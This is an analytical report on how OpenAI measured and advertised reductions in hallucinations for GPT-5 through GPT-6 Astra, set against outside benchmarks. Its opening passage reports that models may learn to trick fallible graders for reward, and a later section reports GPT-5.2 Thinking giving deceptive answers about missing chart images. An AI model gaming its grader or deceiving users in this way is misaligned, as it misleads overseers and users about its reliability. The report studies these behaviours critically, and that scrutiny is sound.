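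OpenAI warns in the GPT-5 system card that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. It also says that it scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and used the score as a reward in training. It says that reducing hallucinations was a focus of training, but does not say how it rewarded accurate answers or whether it used the same grader for training and testing.

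According to TBPN Digest's summary *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025), Schwarzer, who led much of the research for GPT-5, attributed hallucinations to a faulty reward function and described penalizing the model for asserting false information. Given the scale of training, an AI grader probably judged which statements were false. The summary doesn't identify the grader, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it resembled those behind the launch figures. If it did, the 65% reduction in wrong claims could partly reflect what GPT-5 Thinking had learned about its grader.

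## Comparisons with older models, settings and later releases

The "80% fewer" figure compares two models under one set of conditions, so its meaning would be unclear even if the grading were perfect. OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which it had found to hallucinate more than its predecessor. It tested both models with web search, which many programs that call the model don't use. When OpenAI repeated the test four months later, GPT-5 Thinking's own rates were very different.

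### o3 as the point of comparison

OpenAI had released o3 and the smaller o4-mini four months before GPT-5. In the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which OpenAI (2025) published on 16 April, it compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on two sets of short questions. One was SimpleQA. The other was PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | PersonQA, correct | PersonQA, hallucination rate | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, hallucination rate |
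|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, and o4-mini three times as often. OpenAI had expected this of o4-mini, because smaller models have less world knowledge. The company observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and said more research was needed to understand the cause.

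If the PersonQA rate is a share of all questions, as the SimpleQA rate is, o1 declined to answer 37% of the questions and o3 only 8%. About 25% of o1's answers were wrong, compared with 36% of o3's. So o3 was less reliable when it answered, but much of the doubling in the PersonQA rate came about because it answered more often. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it got.

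A baseline with many errors makes the next model's improvement look larger. If o1's rate in the ChatGPT test was half of o3's, as it was on PersonQA, then GPT-5 Thinking's 4.8% is a 56% reduction from o1, compared with 78% from o3. OpenAI didn't report o1's rate in that test. However, o1 did only slightly better than o3 on the health conversations.

GPT-4o is a more useful check, because OpenAI included it in the ChatGPT test. It made a major error in 20.6% of its answers, almost as often as o3, so GPT-5 Thinking's rate would be 77% lower than GPT-4o's. Using o3 as the baseline therefore hardly affects the 80% claim about ChatGPT answers, but it matters much more for the claim about long answers, because GPT-4o did about as well as GPT-5 Thinking on LongFact without browsing.

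OpenAI also had a good reason to choose o3, the model GPT-5 Thinking replaced. The GPT-5 card says that OpenAI compares each model with its predecessor to understand the progression of safety. This comparison is the most relevant one for people who had been using o3. But o3 had done worse than o1 on OpenAI's own tests, so the comparison can't separate new progress from recovery.

### Browsing, reasoning effort and the router

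The best figures for how much browsing changed GPT-5 Thinking's error rate come from December 2025, when OpenAI repeated the ChatGPT test for the release of GPT-5.2. OpenAI published the results as charts, and the numbers here come from two secondary sources. Aigazine reports that 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers had at least one major error. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025), citing Mashable, gives a hallucination rate of 16.8%.

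The first figure is probably the rate with browsing and the second the rate without it. The same two sources give 8.8% and 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. These match OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.2, which reports that 91.2% of GPT-5.1's answers were free of errors with search and 87.3% without. If the GPT-5 Thinking figures follow the same pattern, a developer who asked the model these questions without search would have received more than twice as many faulty answers as a ChatGPT user with search.

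The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI usually tests near the top of the range. It ran GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5.2 at the maximum available, and warned that its research environment can produce slightly different output from ChatGPT. It didn't report GPT-5's hallucination rates at lower effort, so we don't know how much the setting mattered. The setting can also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was especially large at very low reasoning settings.

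In ChatGPT, the error rate also depended on how often the router chose each model. In the August test, 11.6% of GPT-5 Main's answers contained a major error, compared with 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's. If the router had sent a random tenth of those questions to Thinking, the combined rate would have been about 10.9%. If it had sent a random half, the rate would have been 8.2%. In practice, the router sends more complex questions to Thinking, and errors may be more likely on those questions. OpenAI didn't say in the system card what share of questions went to each model, and the share can change because OpenAI keeps training the router.

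The table shows how the published rates apply to different users:

| Situation | Model | Browsing | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, everyday question | GPT-5 Main | On | 11.6% (August 2025) |
| ChatGPT, question sent to the reasoning model | GPT-5 Thinking | On | 4.8% (August), 7.3% (December) |
| Program calling the API without search | GPT-5 Thinking | Off | 16.8% (December) |
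| ChatGPT, after reaching the usage limit | Mini versions | On | Not in OpenAI's chart |

### Margins of error

OpenAI gave no margins of error for its hallucination rates, although it accounted for chance variation elsewhere in the same documents. In the GPT-5 card, it said that several differences between models in the tests for forbidden content were not statistically significant. In the GPT-5.2 card, it explained how it calculated 95% confidence intervals for capability tests.

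A 95% margin of error shows roughly how far a measured rate could be from the true rate because of which questions the test happened to include. For a rate p measured on n answers, it is about 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). With 1,000 answers, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of 4.8% has a margin of about 1.3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3.5% and 6.1%.

OpenAI didn't disclose how many answers it used in the ChatGPT test. The next table shows what different sample sizes would mean for the headline figures.

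| Answers per model | GPT-5 Thinking's rate (4.8%) | Its reduction against o3 (78%) | GPT-5 Main's reduction against GPT-4o (44%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.8% to 7.8% | 57% to 89% | 10% to 65% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% to 6.1% | 71% to 84% | 31% to 54% |
| 10,000 | 4.4% to 5.2% | 76% to 80% | 40% to 47% |

Even with 200 answers, chance couldn't explain GPT-5 Thinking's lead over o3. GPT-5 Main's improvement would be much less certain. These ranges assume that the models' results are independent. If all the models answered the same prompts, comparing them question by question would probably give narrower ranges.

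SimpleQA has enough questions to rule out chance as the reason for GPT-5 Thinking's lower hallucination rate, but not for its slightly higher accuracy. Results can also vary for other reasons. OpenAI reported o3's hallucination rate on SimpleQA as 51% in April 2025 and 46% in August, and its accuracy as 49% and then 54%. The GPT-5 card's only explanation is a general note that comparison values come from the latest versions of live models and may vary slightly. The five-point drop in o3's hallucination rate, with no change of name, was almost as large as the six-point gap between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. To its credit, OpenAI used the lower o3 figure as the baseline, which made GPT-5 Thinking's improvement look smaller.

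### A second set of figures for GPT-5

GPT-5 Thinking's two error rates moved in opposite directions between the August and December tests. In August, 4.5% of its claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers had a major error. According to Aigazine, the share of wrong claims fell to 1.1% in December, about a quarter of the August rate, while the share of answers with a major error rose by about half, to 7.3%.

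OpenAI described nearly the same test in December as in August, with prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and an AI grader with web access. In August it had defined the claim-level rate as covering "minor or major errors", while in December it wrote only of claims with "a factual error". It didn't mention the earlier figures or say whether it had changed the prompts or the grader. It repeated the note that values for older models may vary slightly, but slight variation doesn't explain a fourfold drop.

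If 1.1% of claims were wrong in December and 7.3% of answers had a major error, the average answer must have contained at least 6.6 claims. In August it contained about 7.5. If the average was the same in December, nearly all the wrong claims that month must have been major errors, compared with perhaps only a seventh in August. The grader may therefore have stopped counting most minor errors.

Alternatively, the grader may have divided answers into many more claims. With 30 claims per answer, an error rate of 1.1% would mean about 0.33 wrong claims per answer, almost the same as in August. But this wouldn't explain why more answers had a major error. That would require harder prompts, or a grader that was better at finding errors or quicker to call them major. With 1,000 answers in each test, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

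### What OpenAI claimed for GPT-5.2

The secondary reports give these December figures for GPT-5 Thinking and its two successors:

| Model | Wrong claims, browsing on | Answers with a major error, browsing on | Answers with a major error, apparently browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

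In its launch post, OpenAI claimed that responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. This is true only with search, where the reported rates were 6.1% for GPT-5.2 and 8.8% for GPT-5.1. Without search, the rates were 12.0% and 12.7%, a reduction of about 6%.

Here too, the baseline made the improvement look larger, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 with browsing. In the table, GPT-5.2 had 34% fewer answers with a major error than GPT-5.1, but only 21% fewer than GPT-5. In the system card published the same day, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 more modestly as "on par with (or slightly better) than its predecessors".

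OpenAI also seems to have left out the word "major" again. The launch post refers to answers "without errors", but its 8.8% for GPT-5.1 is the same as the card's rate for *major* errors. GPT-5.2's rates differ slightly between the two documents, possibly because of different reasoning settings. OpenAI used maximum reasoning effort for the post but didn't state the setting for the card's hallucination test.

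GPT-5.2 Thinking did much worse than its predecessors on another of OpenAI's tests, which measures how often a model gives deceptive answers about missing chart images. GPT-5 Thinking had done so 9% of the time. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI split the test into prompts with strict rules for the output, such as "Only output an integer", and prompts with looser rules. GPT-5.1 Thinking failed about 34% of the time on both. GPT-5.2 Thinking failed 89% of the time with strict rules and 54% with looser ones.

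OpenAI attributes these answers to GPT-5.2 prioritizing the user's instructions over admitting that the image was missing. That is plausible for the strict prompts, since an integer leaves no room to mention the missing image, but it is less convincing for the other prompts. OpenAI again classed these answers as deception, so they don't affect the claimed reduction of 30%.

### Tests built from errors that users reported

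In 2026, OpenAI increasingly based its accuracy claims on other kinds of questions. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no hallucination section among its baseline safety evaluations. Instead, OpenAI gave two figures in the launch post, based on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar test.

For the fast models, VentureBeat reported OpenAI's results for GPT-5.3 Instant, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported an OpenAI result for GPT-5.5 Instant. In August 2026, OpenAI published a comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

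| Model | Questions | Reported improvement | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Medicine, finance and law | 26.8% fewer hallucinations with search, 19.7% without | An earlier model |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Based on user feedback | 22.5% fewer hallucinations with search | An earlier model |
| GPT-5.4 | Errors flagged by users | 33% fewer false claims, 18% fewer answers with any error | GPT-5.2 |
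| GPT-5.5 | Errors flagged by users | Claims "23% more likely" to be correct, 3% fewer answers with an error | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Errors flagged by users | 37.3% fewer inaccuracies | Apparently GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finance, medicine and law | 68% fewer answers with an error | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Finance, medicine and law | 62% fewer answers with an error | GPT-5.5 Instant |

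OpenAI says it uses flagged conversations to focus on cases in which errors are harming users. These conversations also make a harder test, which separates good models better than one on which they all make few mistakes. But users flag only the errors they notice, so a convincing false statement may never enter the test.

Flagged conversations can also favor the newer model. Suppose two models each consistently get 10% of questions wrong, but a different 10%. On a test made only of questions the first model got wrong, the first would have an error rate of 100% and the second 0%, even though they are equally reliable overall. OpenAI says the flagged conversations came from users of its earlier models but doesn't say which models, so it's hard to judge how much this affects its comparisons.

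The two GPT-5.5 figures in the table, 23% and 3%, differ so much because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer than GPT-5.4. For example, if GPT-5.4 made ten claims per answer and each had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 40% of its answers would contain an error. If GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be wrong but it made 12 or 13 per answer, the share would still be about 39%, although each answer would contain more correct information.

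OpenAI said GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but it probably meant 23% less likely to be wrong. The literal reading is possible only if at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct.

In a separate test on representative ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. It suspected that its process for removing identifying details was producing false positives, possibly to a different extent for each model. Such details were also removed from the flagged conversations, so those results might have the same problem, though OpenAI doesn't discuss this.

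### The claim of 68% fewer errors for GPT-5.6

The 68% reduction for GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest in the table. It is a reduction in answers with at least one factual error, measured on financial, medical and legal prompts that call for factual detail. OpenAI credits the improvement partly to the model's better use of the sources it finds.

The baseline was GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model that GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna replaced in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), paying users of Sol also got a slider for how much effort ChatGPT puts into a response. Some of the 68% could therefore come from extra reasoning, depending on the setting OpenAI used. As with o3, the baseline was the model being replaced, so the comparison is relevant to ChatGPT users, but it doesn't show how Sol compares with the slower GPT-5.5.

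The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" also covers two models. OpenAI released one in July, and it remained in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and ChatGPT Work. The 68% figure is for the August version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

### GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI again used conversations that users had flagged. It measured how often Astra made any factual error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. The second measure is useful because it checks for a known mistake, but a model can avoid that mistake and still make a new one.

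OpenAI reported "substantially fewer" factual errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol and gave the rates in a chart. It warned that it expected these rates to be much higher than those in ordinary use and that readers should not treat them as production rates. Comparing them with GPT-5 Thinking's 4.8% therefore can't show whether ChatGPT became more or less reliable.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". OpenAI listed this benchmark under alignment, and it appears to measure false claims about what the model itself can do. The post says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities, which fits the two rates. Astra's 4.2% is therefore not comparable with GPT-5 Thinking's 4.8%.

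These rates also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post. Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2% by the following evening. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was therefore 66% lower than Sol's at first, and briefly 79% lower.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the tools around it and the test run, and that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the performance available to users. But a few points is a large change when the rate is only 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was not surprised by late changes, and wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revise a score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, objected that the system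 card doesn't even give the number of test items.

OpenAI also says in the post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", which for an error rate presumably means the lowest rate. Choosing the best of several runs makes a model look better even if effort has no effect. If five runs of 1,000 answers each had a true error rate of 10%, the lowest measured rate would be about 8.9% on average.

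### Whether the percentages can be chained

Multiplying these reductions doesn't reliably show how far hallucinations have fallen since o3. It already gives a different result from comparing the published rates at GPT-5.2. In August 2025, GPT-5 Thinking had 78% fewer answers with a major error than o3. In December, GPT-5.2 Thinking had 21% fewer than GPT-5 Thinking. Multiplying what remains after each step (0.22 × 0.79) gives a reduction of about 83% from o3 to GPT-5.2. Comparing the published rates directly, 22.0% for o3 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2, gives 74%. Without a December result for o3, we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

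The most defensible way to combine OpenAI's reported reductions is from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and then to GPT-5.5, because for both steps OpenAI used flagged conversations and counted answers with an error. The reductions of 18% and 3% combine to about 20%. Even this figure assumes that OpenAI used the same conversations and grader for both releases, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

OpenAI's comparisons do not form a continuous series after GPT-5.5. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant instead of GPT-5.5, and used different questions. It then compared Astra with Sol, but according to a footnote in the Astra launch post, it used the version of Sol in the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work. That version differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which is the one the 68% figure describes.

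The reductions of 30%, 18%, 3% and 68% and Astra's 66% can't be meaningfully combined because they cover a mix of general ChatGPT questions, flagged conversations, professional advice and a model's claims about its own abilities. Multiplying them would produce the misleading claim that Astra makes 94% fewer errors than GPT-5.1. To compare Astra with GPT-5, a tester would have to give both models the same questions, with the same settings and grader.

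## What outside tests of GPT-5 found

Outside researchers have tested GPT-5 on expert questions, on conversations that call for citations and on summaries of supplied articles. They report overall hallucination rates from 1.4% to 81%, with rates for single subjects as high as almost 93%. These results mostly fit the figures OpenAI published for similar tasks. None of these tests checks OpenAI's claimed reductions of 45% and 80%, because only OpenAI can rerun the test behind them.

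### Which of OpenAI's tests outsiders can repeat

SimpleQA is the easiest test to repeat because its questions and reference answers are public. Haas and colleagues came close to repeating it with their corrected version, and their error rate for GPT-5 was within four percentage points of OpenAI's.

LongFact and FActScore are harder to repeat exactly. The questions and OpenAI's instructions to the grader are public, but a tester would have to guess how OpenAI counted "unsure" claims and whether it asked the models for as much detail as possible. The tester would also need the same version of o3 as the grader, and the web pages that o3 searches will have changed since 2025, so an exact match would be luck. A tester could still check the more important claim, that GPT-5 Thinking makes about a fifth as many false statements as o3, by running both models under the same new conditions.

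Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's published LongFact rate without measuring it again, so their paper does not check that figure.

Outsiders can't repeat the test on ChatGPT conversations, because OpenAI withheld both the prompts and the grader's instructions. Privacy is a good reason to withhold real conversations, even anonymous ones, but it doesn't explain the other gaps in OpenAI's description. Outsiders could collect similar questions and test GPT-5 on them, but if the result differed from OpenAI's, nobody could tell whether OpenAI had made a mistake or the questions were harder.

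### Expert questions without web search

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, released the AA-Omniscience benchmark on 16 November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, each with one short, exact answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

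Jackson and colleagues test the models without web access. They think a model's own knowledge matters even if it can normally search, because it needs to know something about a field to search it well, for instance to understand an acronym. They also tell each model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

An AI grader marks each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers not marked correct, including partially correct ones. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The table combines the published results with figures calculated from them.

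| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers marked right or wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% | −6 |

GPT-5 tied with xAI's Grok 4 for the most correct answers. Despite the advice to abstain, it declined to answer or gave a partially correct answer on only about 12% of the questions. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus gave slightly fewer correct answers but ranked first because it gave far fewer wrong ones.

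The 81% looks like a rebuttal of OpenAI, but the equivalent rate from OpenAI's own SimpleQA figures is 89%.

The ranking depends partly on the penalty for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues admit that a model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. They suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point, which would give GPT-5 a score of about 14 and Claude 4.1 Opus about 20. GPT-5 moves ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than roughly a sixth of the credit for a correct one, which seems too low for questions about law or medicine.

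Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's. Like GPT-5 Thinking Mini on SimpleQA, Haiku got its low rate by declining to answer more often. When the models gave a definite answer, Haiku was wrong 58% of the time and GPT-5 was wrong 56% of the time.

### Conversations that call for citations

Fan and colleagues' benchmark, HalluHard, is closer to the way people use a chatbot for research. It has 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and coding. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another AI model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so the tested model gives three answers in all. It must cite sources for its factual claims, except in coding.

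Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI research tools, and some are modeled on past bar exams. Half the papers used for the research questions have more than 1,000 citations, and half have between 5 and 30. All the papers date from 2023 or earlier, so that they could have been in the models' training data.

The grader then checks whether each citation is accurate and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Under the instructions for the legal questions, a citation with the wrong year fails, and so does a claim that its source only partly supports. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", with a citation to the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but according to it, the answers shouldn't change over time, so the claim fails.

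For coding, the grader instead looks for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and one invention is enough to fail the whole answer.

| Subject | GPT-5, reasoning off | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 52.8% | 46.9% | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 91.1% | 87.3% | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
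| Medicine | 92.8% | 83.8% | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 50.3% | 41.2% | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 71.8% | 64.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Fan and colleagues' grader can reject a true claim if the cited source doesn't support it, so these rates don't mean that 87% of what GPT-5 Thinking writes about research is false. Suppose a model gives the correct dose of a drug but cites a guideline that doesn't mention the dose. Their grader would reject the claim, but OpenAI's LongFact grader would accept it after confirming the dose elsewhere on the web. The stricter rule is reasonable for a test of citations, because a reader couldn't verify the dose from the cited guideline.

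On the research questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking's citations failed the accuracy check 28.1% of the time without search and 6.4% with it. They failed the support check much more often, 73.8% of the time without search and 51.6% with it. Search helps a model find real papers, but Fan and colleagues note that the models often can't open the PDFs they find.

In law, search made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate, which was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, a gap small enough to be chance. Fan and colleagues say that GPT-5.2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 both hallucinate about 30% of the time with search, but in their results that is true only of Opus. They didn't test GPT-5 itself with search.

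Reasoning helped GPT-5 in all four subjects, though not in every programming language. In Python, GPT-5 failed on 34.7% of answers with reasoning on, compared with 28.7% with reasoning off. Reasoning lowered the failure rate in the three less common languages, especially Scala, where it fell from 63.3% to 41.3%.

Outside coding, error rates also rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they found some direct evidence of this. Of 223 incorrect references in GPT-5 Thinking's first answers to research questions, 21 reappeared later in the same conversation.

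### Summaries of a supplied article

Vectara, a company that sells search and AI-agent software, measures whether a model adds anything to a text when summarizing it. For its *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara asked each model to summarize 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and scored the 831 that no model refused to summarize. Vectara trained a detection model to compare each summary with its source. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the detection model classified as inconsistent with the source.

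These are the results for OpenAI models on 12 August 2025, five days after GPT-5's release:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.8% | 79.5 words |
| GPT-5, high effort | 1.4% | 96.4 words |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 77.8 words |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 84.1 words |
| o1 | 2.4% | 73.0 words |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 4.9% | 83.6 words |
| o3 | 6.8% | 77.7 words |

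TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported a gap of 0.09 percentage points between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. That is less than one summary in 831, so the two models were level. GPT-5's summaries were about 24% longer, which gave it more chances to make a mistake, but the result still doesn't support the headline.

As Vectara argues, its test measures the kind of error that matters for the many products that search a set of documents and have a model summarize what they find. Vectara also calls the test a good analogue for how truthful models are overall, which is hard to accept when GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, did better than o3. Summarizing a short article requires almost no knowledge of the world, and Fan and colleagues argue that such tests partly measure whether a model obeys the instruction to use only the supplied text.

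The result also depends heavily on the articles. In late 2025, Vectara introduced a harder version of its test with more than 7,700 articles, including some on law, medicine, finance and technical manuals. Some are up to 32,000 tokens long, or very roughly 24,000 words. GPT-5's hallucination rate rose from 1.4% on the old version to more than 10% on the new one. Vectara also rewrote its instructions to the models, so the articles may not explain the whole increase, but it found that longer and more complex articles generally led to more errors.

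### A test that included ChatGPT's automatic mode

Most outside testers call GPT-5 through the API, which bypasses ChatGPT's router. *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025), from the University of Hong Kong's business school, is an exception. It ranks 37 models and lists GPT-5 (Auto) as a unified system alongside GPT-5 (Thinking). It scores facts separately from following instructions and staying consistent with the supplied context, which share one score.

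| Model | Facts | Instructions and context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) | 73 | 92 |
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 72 | 100 |
| GPT-5 (Auto) | 68 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 80 |
| o3 | 49 | 100 |

Higher scores are better. On facts, both GPT-5 systems did much better than the models they replaced, and GPT-5 (Thinking) was about level with the best of the other models. The school's announcement omits the number of questions, who graded the answers and whether the models could search. All 37 scores for instructions and context are multiples of 4, which would fit a test of only 25 items. If the test was that small, a perfect score is less impressive than it looks, and a four-point difference between two models amounts to one item.

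### Why 1% and 81% can both be right

The table lists OpenAI's figures for LongFact and SimpleQA alongside the outside results. Where a test covered more than one GPT-5 model, the table shows the reasoning model's result unless stated otherwise.

| Test | Task | Search | Judge | What the result means | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts, by OpenAI | Long answers on well-documented topics | Off | o3 | False claims ÷ all claims | 1.1% |
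| Vectara, original | Summaries of short articles | Off, article supplied | Vectara's detection model | Inconsistent summaries ÷ all summaries | 1.4% (high effort), 4.9% (minimal) |
| Vectara, harder version | Summaries of longer and more technical articles | Off, article supplied | Vectara's detection model | Inconsistent summaries ÷ all summaries | More than 10% |
| SimpleQA, by OpenAI | Short questions about obscure facts | Off | AI model | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 40% |
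| SimpleQA Verified, by Haas and colleagues | A corrected selection of the same questions | Off | AI model | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 43.7% |
| AA-Omniscience | Short questions for experts | Off | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 49% |
| AA-Omniscience | The same | Off | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 81% |
| HalluHard, law | Conversations with citations | Off | GPT-5-mini | Claims with a failed citation ÷ cited claims checked | 46.9% |
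| HalluHard, research | Conversations with citations | Off | GPT-5-mini | Claims with a failed citation ÷ cited claims checked | 87.3% |
| HKU Business School | Factual questions and false premises | Not stated | Not stated | Score out of 100, higher is better | 72 |

Part of the range comes from dividing by different totals. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 answered 49% of all questions wrongly, which is 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly. A model that answered 98.8% of a test's questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 81% of the rest would have rates of about 1% and 81%.

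Question difficulty accounts for much more. LongFact asks about topics that many web pages cover and lets the model choose which facts to mention, while AA-Omniscience asks for one particular fact, which the model can avoid only by declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues also tested their questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough.

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) shows how strongly such selection can affect a benchmark. Alansari and Luqman tested 17 models on 1,153 Arabic questions. They dropped every question on which at most two models hallucinated, which removed more than 70% of the set and left 327. They then wrote 500 more questions aimed at the weaknesses they had seen. A high error rate on a benchmark built this way shows where models fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

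Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. GPT-5 Thinking's 1.1% on LongFact and 87.3% on HalluHard's research questions are both shares of claims in long answers. But a claim counts as an error on LongFact if it is false, and on HalluHard if the model didn't accurately cite a source that supports it. Half of HalluHard's research questions also concern little-known papers. So someone who asks GPT-5 for an introduction to a well-known subject should expect a rate closer to 1.1%, while someone who asks it for a referenced literature review without search should expect one closer to 87.3%.

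### Better than o3, but not always better than GPT-4o

The outside tests support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 Thinking hallucinates less than o3. On Vectara's original test, GPT-5 at high effort had a hallucination rate 79% lower than o3's, close to the 80% reduction OpenAI reported, though the tasks have little in common. The University of Hong Kong's ranking also put GPT-5 well ahead on facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the improvement was small and came from declining to answer more often, as in OpenAI's results.

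Vectara found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o hallucinated at about the same rate, which matches OpenAI's LongFact chart. Vectara's results again suggest that o3 was an unusually weak baseline, because o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o all did better. In the Hong Kong ranking, however, GPT-5 (Auto) scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o on facts. GPT-5 therefore probably improved on GPT-4o at recalling facts and spotting false premises, but not at summarizing short articles, where GPT-4o already made few mistakes.

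On Vectara's test, GPT-5's hallucination rate at minimal reasoning effort was 4.9%, more than three times GPT-4o's. OpenAI reported no hallucination rates for GPT-5 at this setting. GPT-5 at minimal effort isn't the same as GPT-5 Main, the fast model in ChatGPT, so this result doesn't contradict the 45% claim. But a developer who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 at minimal effort, to save time or money, could have ended up with less accurate summaries.

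HalluHard includes neither GPT-4o nor o3, so it can't show whether GPT-5 improved on them. None of these testers gave GPT-5 a sample of everyday ChatGPT questions with search on, the conditions behind OpenAI's best-known figures.

### Weak points of the outside tests

AA-Omniscience and HalluHard are independent of OpenAI as a company, but both relied on its models. GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the questions in AA-Omniscience, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the wording may suit models from the GPT-5 family. If it does, GPT-5's score of −10 is too high. For HalluHard, GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions and also judged the answers. If it graded models from its own family more leniently, that would also have helped GPT-5.

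Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions also contain a few odd rules. If the right answer is version "1.5.0" of a program, "1.5" is graded as incorrect, although the instructions describe it as "correct but incomplete". "100.2 million" is graded as correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. These rules can move a score slightly, but they can't explain a rate of 81%. Jackson and colleagues also ran some models ten times and found that the index barely changed. They released 600 questions, a tenth of the total, which others can use to check their work, and kept the rest private so that developers can't train models on the answers.

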